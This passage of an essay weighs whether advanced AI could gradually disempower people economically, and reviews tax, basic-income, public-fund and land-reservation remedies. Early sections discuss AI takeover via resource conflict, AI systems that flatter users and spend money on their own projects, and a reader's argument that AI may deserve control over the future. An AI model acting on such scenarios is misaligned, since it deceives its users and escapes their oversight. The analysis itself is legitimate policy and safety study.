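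They compare a state funded by AI with a *rentier state*, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use that money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969, and it still is. That suggests that oil money makes it easier for a government to ignore its citizens but doesn't force it to.

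Every dictator so far, including those funded by oil, has needed human soldiers and police, who can join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with capable autonomous weapons and surveillance might not need their consent, and could stop protests before they spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections would continue after such changes but lose much of their effect.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that political problems should be addressed through politics. They are right that losing wages doesn't automatically mean losing the vote. But votes protect people only if officials and machines carry out what voters choose, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would.

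AI systems could also threaten property directly. Growiec and colleagues suggest that an AI takeover could begin with a conflict over energy, land and minerals. Growiec and Prettner add that such a conflict could arise without any hostility towards people, simply because AI systems had different goals and needed the same resources. They think prolonged competition among several AI systems would also harm people's access to resources, even if none ever won outright.

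The growth example suggests that taking people's property would become less tempting to agents over time. When the holdings are equal, seizing everything people own would immediately double the agents' capital, which would otherwise take almost four years. By year 60, seizing everything would gain them only about two months' growth. Agents might then prefer to leave people alone, especially if violating people's property rights made agents trust other property rights less. But people would also have far less to defend themselves with by then, so their safety would depend on the agents' lack of interest in taking their property.

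### The criticism that a few people would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that most people could gradually lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

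The notes make a similar point about politics. A handful of governments and companies control the most advanced AI. If those systems are loyal and truthful, they will warn the people in charge before competition takes away their power, and a small group should find it fairly easy to agree on a way out. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess is based on a couple of days' thought, not a model, so the number deserves little weight.

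The reasoning behind the claim that people's share would shrink is better. The growth example also supports it, since a few owners who reinvested heavily could keep about half of all capital while everyone else's share almost vanished. Arbel and colleagues likewise observe that someone must receive the income from automated work, and that under present arrangements it may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology.

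If a few people held most of the power, the result would be extreme inequality rather than full decoupling, but most people might hardly notice the difference. An island tenant who is outbid for land goes just as hungry whether the bidder is an ownerless agent or a billionaire who wants the land for a data centre. People could therefore suffer much of the predicted harm even if AI systems never controlled any capital for themselves. The difference matters most when trying to fix the problem, because a government can at least identify the billionaire and tax the income.

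The same notes also try to give the best version of the thesis they criticise. In this version, about twenty companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt and sell them. The systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully faithful to their users. Firms that give them more freedom do better, and people gradually come to see nothing wrong with an AI system spending money on its own projects. Customers prefer systems that flatter them to ones that warn them about the future. Careful investors keep some capital, but their share shrinks because they start fewer AI companies.

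This story is more plausible than one in which every owner stops paying attention, but it depends on AI systems remaining slightly unfaithful for many years while millions of capable ones work on the problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that this state would probably be unstable. Mostly reliable AI systems should help people build better ones, and seriously unreliable systems would pose the more familiar danger of a deliberate takeover.

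Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis leaves out society's resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops in which each loss of influence leads to another, but few in which people notice the loss and fight back. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think a technology means as well as to its measurable effects. They form movements, demand laws and sometimes reverse a trend. The four US states that have banned AI personhood did so before any AI system had accumulated a fortune.

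Resistance makes a gradual decline less likely, but it doesn't ensure a good result. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could alone cause abrupt social upheaval, which might do great harm. Kulveit and colleagues also offer the partial answer that governments and companies that see the danger may still press on because they fear that their rivals will. The main dispute is over how strong that competition is. A few AI companies under one government could probably agree to slow down or share their profits, but this would be much harder for rival states that each saw AI as essential to their survival.

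### Whether the welfare of AI systems counts

All of these arguments measure harm by what happens to people, but some ethical views would also count what happens to AI systems, if those systems can have good or bad lives. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that a peaceful loss of human power need not be bad. The reader suggested that AI systems may deserve a say over the future just as human children do, and compared clinging to control to an aristocracy trying to stop industrialisation to protect its rank.

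Another reader called this surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and asked whether AI systems would show people the same concern. The comparison with children also assumes that AI systems have interests, which is unsettled. If they do, the growth of their economy could be a benefit to weigh against people's losses, though it wouldn't help the island's hungry tenants. If they have no experiences, whatever they accumulate for themselves benefits nobody.

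## Where redistribution would fail and where it would still work

A government could rescue the island's hungry tenants without giving them any land, by taxing the landowners' rents and sharing out the money. The last premise of the argument for decoupling is that this remedy would fail once AI systems controlled most wealth. The premise holds for taxes on what people themselves earn or own, but taxes on things that agents would have to buy or occupy would keep working for as long as a government could enforce them.

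### What taxes can change about people's income

Growiec and colleagues' equation for the income that a country's people have after taxes and transfers is

Inc = (1 − τ_K)(1 − ζ_K)rK + (1 − τ_H)wH + (1 − τ_AI)(1 − ζ_AI)p_AI AI + T

- rK is what physical capital earns, including robots and chips, and ζ_K is the fraction of it that people don't receive, as in the earlier formula. The tax rate on the rest is τ_K.
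- wH is what people earn from work, where H is the amount of work and w the wage. The tax rate on it is τ_H.
- p_AI AI is the price of AI services times the quantity sold. ζ_AI is the fraction of these earnings that people don't receive, and τ_AI is the tax rate on what they do receive.
- T is money that the government pays out equally to everyone, such as a universal basic income, which is a regular payment with no conditions attached.

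Suppose capital in a country earns 500, work 300 and AI services 200, with ζ_K at 20% and ζ_AI at 50%. People then hold 400 + 300 + 100 = 800. A 30% tax on everything they hold raises 240, and if the government pays that back as T, people again have 800. A 60% tax would leave the same total, because taxing what people hold only changes who has the 800. To raise the total, the government must also tax the 200 that people don't hold. A 30% tax on that, also paid out to people, would add 60.

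As in the case of the oil enclave, foreign owners and autonomous AI systems enter the equation in the same way. But they differ for a tax collector, because an agent with its own wallet may lack what a foreign shareholder has: a name, an address and a government that might sign a tax treaty.

### Revenue that stops keeping pace

In the next example, output grows tenfold while agents take over most of the economy. For simplicity, income divides in the same proportions as capital.

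| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent-controlled share | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Income that people hold | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on that income | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| The same revenue as a share of output | 27% | 15% | 3% |
| Revenue from a 5% levy on all output | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Part of the levy that agents pay | 5 | 50 | 450 |

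The income tax still raises slightly more at the end than at the beginning, and that money would buy slightly more bread if the price stayed the same. But revenue stops keeping pace with the economy. That matters for anything agents also bid for, such as land and power, because their bids grow with output and tax revenue barely does. Raising 27% of output in the late stage would take 2,700, almost three times everything people hold.

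The levy keeps pace because it also taxes agents' output. People pay 45 of the 50 at first, but by the late stage agents pay 90% of the levy.

A government could collect such a levy where agents buy power or computing. If those purchases came to a fifth of output, the tax on them would have to be 25% to raise 5% of output. A rate that high would give agents a strong reason to buy elsewhere or use less.

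### Four ways a tax can miss

**The income goes abroad.** A British company that replaces its analysts with an American AI model pays a fee to the American provider. The British company deducts the fee as a business expense, which reduces its taxable profit, and the income is recorded in the United States.

**Tax authorities may not know who receives the income.** A program that keeps its own private key can earn money for years without filing a tax return. A blockchain records the payments but not who, if anyone, controls the account. Registers of agents and the people or companies they act for could provide some of this missing information.

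**Some AI work never involves money.** Programs that swap computing time make no sales, and neither do millions of copies of a model working for one another inside a single company. These exchanges produce no income to tax, although the machines still use electricity.

**The holder refuses to pay.** A tax office can seize a company's bank account or prosecute its directors. An AI agent has no legal standing, so at present it can't owe tax. A government can still pressure an agent through the things it depends on, for example by ordering the stablecoin issuer Circle to freeze the agent's coins or a power company to disconnect its servers.

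A tax on metered electricity would avoid the first three problems if the machines run in the country. The meter reading is the same wherever the owner books the profit, whoever the owner is, and whether or not money changes hands. No choice of tax solves the fourth problem, because a government that needed agents to run its power grid, courts and police might be unable to collect even a perfectly designed tax.

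### What each tax still reaches

The table assumes that agents hold most capital and that the government can still enforce its laws.

| Tax on | What it still reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | People's pay | Everything agents earn |
| Profits | Profits that companies declare in the country | Profits booked abroad or written off against new machines |
| Consumption | What people buy | What agents buy in order to expand |
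| Tokens | AI that a provider sells to customers | Models that companies run for themselves |
| Computing | Chips and data centres in the country | Chips elsewhere |
| Energy | Machines running in the country, whoever owns them | Growth that comes from using power more efficiently |
| Land | Every site that agents occupy | Equipment at sea or in space |

**Wages** are where most governments are exposed. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes could ever raise as a share of GDP:

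(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital earns 40% of income, and less than 10% when capital earns 90%.

**Profits** could be taxed instead, but companies can make their taxable profits small. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, and together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

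One of these breaks, 100% bonus depreciation, lets US companies deduct the full cost of much new equipment at once. A company that earned $100 million and spent it all on qualifying servers could report no taxable profit. This matters for decoupling because the agents most likely to outgrow people are those that reinvest everything, and a company that did so under this rule could owe nothing for as long as it kept expanding. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senator Ron Wyden's draft plan would end federal incentives for data centres, including this one.

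**Consumption** taxes don't penalise investment or depend on wages. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood's finding that these taxes could raise much of the revenue needed while people remain the main consumers. The same work concludes that they may fail later, if AI systems use a large part of output for their own purposes. In the late stage of the example, people could spend at most 1,000, so a 20% sales tax would raise no more than 2% of output.

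### Taxing tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and their providers usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on the bill. If the rate were 10% and a customer used $1 worth of tokens, the provider would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without their own AI companies would also collect it.

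The cloud company that runs the model would use its own logs to check the number of tokens. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the two less intrusive methods don't work yet. They have no ready solution for companies that run open-source models on their own chips. They suggest research into hardware monitoring and an international register of advanced chips.

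The writer Dave Friedman has made four objections to token taxes, which Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, summarises:

- A token is an accounting unit and not a measure of value.
- Providers decide how to split text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service.
- The price of a token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year.
- A tax on domestic providers works like a subsidy for foreign ones.

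The third objection seriously undermines a fixed charge. If tokens cost $1 and the charge is 10 cents, the tax is 10%. A year later the same tokens would cost half a cent, and the charge would be 20 times their price. A percentage surcharge, in effect a sales tax on AI, avoids this problem. It also makes the number of tokens much less important, because the tax office could work from the customer's bill.

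That weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing tokens. They reject a tax on computing operations because doubling a model's efficiency would halve the tax on the same work. But if the provider passed on the saving by halving its price, their own surcharge would also raise half as much.

The biggest problem with using Irwin and colleagues' proposed tax to address decoupling is that it would apply only to final customers. It exempts AI that businesses use as an input, because taxing that could discourage investment. A person who asked an agent to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but a steel company's agents could buy AI services to build more robots without paying it. The proposal explicitly deals with the period when people are still the main consumers, and it would leave a machine economy almost untaxed.

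A US bill would define the tax more broadly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in August. Major AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The tax would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

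Charging the higher of two amounts makes redefining a token less useful, and including deals with affiliates makes it harder to hide revenue inside a corporate group. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that agents had run from the start would have no workforce to cut, so it might owe nothing.

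### Which tax reaches the surplus that lasts

Wossnig built a simulation to find out which tax would reach the profits that remain after automation is complete. It follows 2,000 people, the companies they work for, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods. Every payment goes to someone else in the model, so money can't appear from nowhere. Robots gradually replace workers in routine jobs, and AI replaces skilled workers.

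In the main version, a foreign company owns the AI model and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value added in skilled work, or about 13% of the country's output. Competition drives the return on ordinary machines close to zero, so the fee is the only large surplus left. The company spends the fee on shares in the country's businesses.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI (% of output) | Foreign share of capital at the end |
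|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with all computing at home | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect but falls on machines that earn little. Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the fee is deductible. The two taxes that work are collected where customers pay.

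Growiec and colleagues' equation would apply equally if the foreign company were an autonomous AI system that reinvested all its income. The last column would then show the agent-controlled share, and a 10% levy would cut it from 69% to 51%. This is encouraging because the government wouldn't need to find or even identify the owner. But the levy depends on paying customers inside the country, so agents that sold only to one another in no particular country would escape it.

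The simulation also tests two objections to AI taxes. One is that taxing the base shrinks it. When Wossnig let the AI company supply less as the levy rose, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level, and revenue was 5–25% lower than if the company had not cut back. Revenue still kept rising as the levy rose to 40%. But the model caps how much output the tax can destroy in each period, so it can't rule out a point beyond which raising the rate would reduce revenue.

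The other objection is that AI would move abroad. The levy still raised 3.7% of output when 80% of the computing moved offshore, because it depends on where the customers are. But an owner that was good at booking its fee in low-tax countries cut the government's revenue from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output, even with the AI levy, the tax on departing fees and the other domestic measures all in force. It also ended up with 48% of the country's capital instead of 34%.

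These figures depend on several assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it from data, and leading AI companies still lose money. A 30% tax on outgoing fees is above what most treaties allow. If the owner spent the fee on imported goods instead of shares, it would end up with none of the country's capital, though output would be much lower. If the fee grew as automation advanced, the untaxed owner would end up with 82% to 99% of the capital.

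Growiec and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about what to tax. In their model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income falls towards zero, while robots and chips become the bottleneck and account for nearly all income. A tax on physical capital would therefore work, while a token tax would eventually raise almost nothing.

The disagreement is over what will stay scarce. Wossnig assumes that anyone can buy machines but only one company owns the best model. Growiec and colleagues assume that a model can run on as many chips as exist, so the number of chips limits growth. In Wossnig's simulation, if rival models catch up, the licence fee disappears and the levy has nothing to tax. Open-weight models make it more likely that rivals will catch up. A government that can't tell whether the best model or the chips will stay scarce could tax both AI revenue and physical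 computing, though one of the two taxes will probably raise little.

### Power, computing and land

Taxing physical inputs such as electricity, which power companies already meter in kilowatt-hours, makes it unnecessary to define AI. A robot tax would require counting robots, and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum, a policy group, asked how anyone would do that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

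Virginia, which has more data centres than any other US state, enacted the country's first tax on their electricity on June 29, 2026, as Koklanaris (2026) reported in *Va. Has Nation's First Electricity Tax On Data Centers*. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until the end of June 2028, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, the power company collects the tax, but data centres must also pay it on electricity they generate themselves, even from wind or solar. Generating their own electricity would otherwise be the easiest way to avoid the tax.

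Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use applies whether a centre serves a hospital, a bank or an agent that nobody owns. But the state will refund any revenue above $600 million a year, a limit it reaches once data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that point the tax has the same weakness as the income tax in the example, because the state gets nothing more however much the industry grows. Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that revenue was still slow to arrive in October.

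Even without a cap, revenue from a fixed charge per kilowatt-hour could shrink as a share of output as machines became more efficient. If the economy in the example used only three times as much power to produce ten times as much output, an energy tax that began at 5% of output would fall to 1.5%. Governments could raise the rate over time, or tax the value of the power instead of the quantity.

A federal law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 gives states another way to redistribute income from machines to households through electricity bills. It requires owners of AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines to pay the full cost of their electricity service and the infrastructure built for it. The law does not tax these sites, but states may charge them more than it costs to serve them and pass the surplus to other customers, according to Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto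 miners pay for grid expansion* (2026).

A tax on **computing** applies to the machines themselves. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for governments to cap the production of robots and chips, sell permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to everyone. Companies would have to buy permits before their machines earned anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits. Countries would need to cooperate, because if only one imposed a cap, companies would move their factories elsewhere.

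**Land** can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much there is. On the island in the earlier example, agents spend $80 million a year on sites and the residents can afford $20 million, which gets them only 200 of the 400 hectares they need. If the government took 25% of all land rents and gave the money to the residents, they would bid more, and total rents would rise to about $133 million. The residents would pay $53 million of that, or 40%, which would get them the 400 hectares they need.

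The landowners would be no worse off than before, because 75% of $133 million is still $100 million. Agents would pay the same $80 million for fewer hectares. In practice, assessors would struggle to separate the value of a site from the value of the data centre on it. Natural resources also earn such a small share of total income today that even a tax that took all of it would not replace taxes on wages. A land tax would raise major revenue only if agents bid up rents, which is also when people would need the money most.

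### Paying for a basic income

A universal basic income is only as secure as the tax that pays for it. Many countries have run trials, but none has adopted one permanently, according to Growiec and colleagues. A basic income seems to discourage work, but less than some people fear. Wossnig cites a US trial in which $1,000 a month reduced labour force participation by two to four percentage points. A drop of that size would hardly matter if machines did nearly all the work.

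Growth is the larger problem, because a fixed payment would become trivial in an economy ten times as large, at least for buying land and power. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to output or capital. In the earlier example, a basic income worth 10% of output would cost 100, then 200, then 1,000. If the money came only from people, it would take 11% of their income in the early stage, 20% in the middle and all of it in the late stage, because their income wouldn't keep pace with output.

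In simpler versions of Wossnig's simulation, two policies combined a universal income with a 15% income tax. The tax didn't cover the payments, and the government's debts compounded to about 420 times output per person. No lender would let a debt grow that large, so a real government would default or cut payments long before then. With a 30% income tax, the simulated government stayed solvent.

A basic income funded by taxes on capital would have a tax base that grows with the machine economy. But owners may move capital abroad or hide it, so Growiec and colleagues think the payment would probably need international coordination. They see universal basic capital, which gives people a share of the capital itself, as less exposed to this problem.

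### Whether states would still want to redistribute

Even if governments could tax agents' income, people would benefit only if governments chose to collect the tax and share the proceeds. Oil-rich states are the usual evidence that they might not. Irwin and colleagues write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty, because the state has no incentive to look after them.

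The claim is made without figures, and it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have long spent oil money on free health care, cheap fuel and government jobs for citizens. Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still want to keep them content. But citizens of these monarchies have little power to remove their rulers or change how the money is spent. A similar state funded by AI could make its people comfortable and still leave them unable to redirect the economy.

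Norway and Alaska show that voters can share in oil wealth without giving up control. Norway puts its oil revenue into a public fund, and Alaska's fund has paid residents a dividend for decades, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* notes. Both had working elections before the oil money arrived. Irwin and colleagues similarly argue that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

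So far, governments have been more eager to attract data centres than to tax them. When Virginia adopted its electricity tax, it kept a sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment that costs the state about $1.9 billion a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). State auditors estimated that each dollar of this exemption brings back about 48 cents in other revenue, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. On that estimate, the exemption still loses the state almost $1 billion a year, while the new tax can raise at most $600 million.

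Some states are reducing tax breaks for data centres. Arizona, for example, paused its sales-tax exemption for them through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). But Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) includes a model law for state legislators that would forbid special taxes on AI, including taxes on computing power and on income from AI. No state had enacted it when the playbook came out in January.

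Smaller countries also risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed the revenue of digital companies, most of them American. An AI levy like the one in Wossnig's simulation would hit many of the same companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the United States would find it harder to punish the whole European Union than one small member.

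Even an established payment depends on political decisions. Because Alaska was short of money in 2016, its governor cut the oil dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid. The state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans who objected could still vote for politicians who promised to restore the full dividend.

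## Giving people lasting claims on machine capital

Alaska's governor could cut the oil dividend because residents had no legal right to a fixed part of the fund's income. People who owned machine capital would have a stronger claim to its income, because a government would have to take their property to stop them from receiving it.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) calls this approach "predistribution" because it changes who owns capital before the capital earns anything. It also works as insurance, because if AI replaces most workers, the shares become valuable just as revenue from wage taxes falls. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but wages and the taxes on them hold up.

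People would need to get the shares early. A surprise one-off tax on existing capital can't discourage investment that has already been made, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors would see it as expropriation and expect another. Paul Christiano also argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time, even though the distribution a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world.

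### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital gives every person a claim on the income from productive capital. In one plan that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue everyone equal "supershares". Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so a company couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad.

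Under universal basic capital, everyone owns some of the capital. A basic income funded by a tax on capital could pay people the same amount this year, but a few owners would still hold the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect those owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

That advantage disappears if people can sell their shares, so Growiec and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate them. Russia's experience supports this. In 1992 its government gave citizens freely tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Prices were soaring, and many people sold their vouchers for a little cash or handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Company managers and other insiders built up large holdings.

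A drawback of banning sales is that someone who urgently needs an operation can't use their share to pay for it. The ban must also cover disguised sales, so courts would have to refuse to enforce a deal in which a lender offers $5,000 today for the next twenty years of payouts. People could still have some choice over their investments. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed that citizens choose among mutual funds using special coupons that they couldn't exchange for money.

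Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give people free access to AI tools they can't afford, according to Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry*. Its value would depend on how the government defined the entitlement. A fixed amount of computing that cost $1,000 at the start would be worth about $1 after ten years if prices halved every year. A fixed share of all computing would grow with the industry, and people could rent out what they didn't use.

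### Public wealth funds

A government can also own capital on everyone's behalf. Norway set up a fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norwegians don't have personal accounts in it. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through its ordinary budget, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation.

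Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a cash dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, so the state could cut payments in 2016 without touching the capital. A fund can therefore last for decades while people's claim on it remains weak.

Norway and Alaska had oil money to invest. Zuckerman objects that the United States, which runs a large deficit, would be borrowing to buy shares in AI companies. The borrowing could pay off if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt, but taxpayers would owe the debt either way.

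The US government already owns shares in companies, but its portfolio gives citizens no claim on the gains. Since President Trump's second term began, the government has announced 43 deals involving company stock, or rights to acquire it, and has spent about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest chip deal was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel. That stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that the portfolio had many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer".

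OpenAI proposed something closer to Norway's model in April 2026. AI companies would provide the initial money for a Public Wealth Fund, which would pay Americans a share of its returns, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI's paper warns that the gains could concentrate in a few firms, including OpenAI. Altman called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

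Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more forceful bill in June. It would make leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue hand over half their stock to a fund as a one-time tax, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. A seven-member commission could also vote the shares to block company decisions it thought were bad for the country.

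This is the kind of tax on existing capital that Korinek and Lockwood consider impractical. It would also create a conflict of interest, because a government that needed AI dividends would have a reason to go easy on AI companies. But the bill also addresses people's say over what the companies do, which dividends alone don't.

### How a fund's share shrinks

A fund can grow every year and still end up with a negligible share of the economy. Suppose a public fund holds 20 of an economy's 100 units of capital, and capital earns 20% a year. The other owners reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 20% a year. The fund pays out three-quarters of its return and reinvests the rest, so it grows by only 5% a year.

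| Year | All capital | Fund that pays out 15 points | Its share | Fund that pays out 5 points | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 249 | 26 | 10% | 40 | 16% |
| 10 | 619 | 33 | 5% | 81 | 13% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 53 | 1.4% | 327 | 8.5% |

In the first year, the economy adds 20 units of capital. The fund earns 4, pays out 3 and keeps 1. To stay at 20% it would have to grow by 4, so it needs another 3 units from elsewhere, which is 15% of all newly formed capital. It needs the same percentage every year. In general, if capital's return equals its growth rate, the fraction of new capital that a fund must receive is

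s × p / g

where s is the share it wants to keep, p is the part of the return it pays out, and g is the growth rate. Here that is 20% × 15/20, or 15%. If the fund paid out only 5 points, it would need 5%.

A fund that pays out less is hard on people at first, because they receive 1 unit in the first year instead of 3. But it grows by 15% a year instead of 5%, and after about twelve years its annual payments are larger too.

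People don't become poorer in either case. Even under the higher payout, their yearly income from the fund rises from 3 to almost 5 units over ten years. The shrinking share matters when they bid against agents for land or power, or when the fund tries to outvote other shareholders.

A single transfer of shares can't prevent this. If the companies in Sanders's plan paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to pay citizens, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The fund would also own nothing of companies founded later, unless it bought shares in them.

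Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proposes a design that would replenish the fund. It argues for taxing capital and using the money to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens", and suggests that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. In the example, the fund needs 3 units in the first year, or 3% of all capital. A yearly transfer of 2.5% would nearly cover this and could hold the fund's share at around 15%.

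Universal basic capital keeps pace with the growing capital stock only if the scheme reinvests nearly all its income or keeps receiving new shares, though Growiec and colleagues write that it is "naturally" indexed to that stock.

Pooling people's holdings could also help. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, partly because they could hire better managers. This advantage would disappear if AI gave everyone equally good investment advice, as in an argument that Astral Codex Ten discusses. Whose share grew would then depend on how much each owner spent.

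### Promises to share windfalls

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptional profits. For example, it might pledge 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion. That is about $20 for each person on Earth. A company could avoid paying by spending its income on expansion, which would keep its reported profit below the threshold.

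A pledge of shares avoids this problem, because shares can gain value even if the company reports no profit. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. The stake would be worth about $50 billion, based on a valuation of close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" in total.

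These are large donations, but they don't make the public an owner. The new fund would be an entity within Anthropic, and the company had not yet explained how the fund would be governed or who would benefit. It might give to established charities or pay "specific populations". Someone who didn't receive an expected payment would have no obvious right to sue. A legislature could make pledges like this much stronger by writing the beneficiaries and the payout rule into law.

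### Permits for chips and robots

Governments could also control how much machine capital companies build. The AI Futures Project proposes capping and auctioning permits for chips and robots. Companies could trade the permits freely, but AI-run industry would operate only in closely monitored special economic zones. Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, because a few owners would still hold the machines.

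The auction would capture value that the cap creates. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and will earn $50,000 over its life, after running costs and a normal return for the investor. A company would pay up to $20,000 for a permit to build it. A million permits could raise $20 billion.

If the government gave the permits away, the companies would keep that $20 billion. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes free permits for the computing that companies use to run their models, mainly to make AI more efficient. It argues that companies would move abroad if they had to buy the permits, and it would give more permits to companies with more users. European power companies received free carbon permits in 2005 but still charged many customers for the permits' market value, and made large windfall profits. Free computing permits could similarly enrich established AI companies at the public's expense.

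Even auctioned permits may not provide a lasting income. If companies buy a permit only when they build a machine, revenue will fall once they reach the cap and build only replacements. A government could avoid this by selling permits that expire each year, or by investing the proceeds in a fund.

### Property that only people can hold

In 2018 Korinek listed three long-run policies for an economy shared with machines: subsistence incomes, steering technological progress, and "human reservation". Human reservation means giving people restricted property rights to protect them in the competition for land and energy.

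The slides don't specify the details, but the earlier island example shows how a reservation could work. Agents there outbid the residents for half the land the residents needed. If the law kept the necessary 400 hectares for human tenants, the residents could rent all of them with their $20 million a year, at $50,000 a hectare. Agents would spend their $80 million on the other 600, at about $133,000 a hectare. Landowners would still collect $100 million a year.

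Reserving land for residents would also protect those whose incomes fell. Agents couldn't outbid them for the reserved land, so its rent would fall along with their incomes. But the economy would probably produce less, because some land would be kept from whoever would pay most for it.

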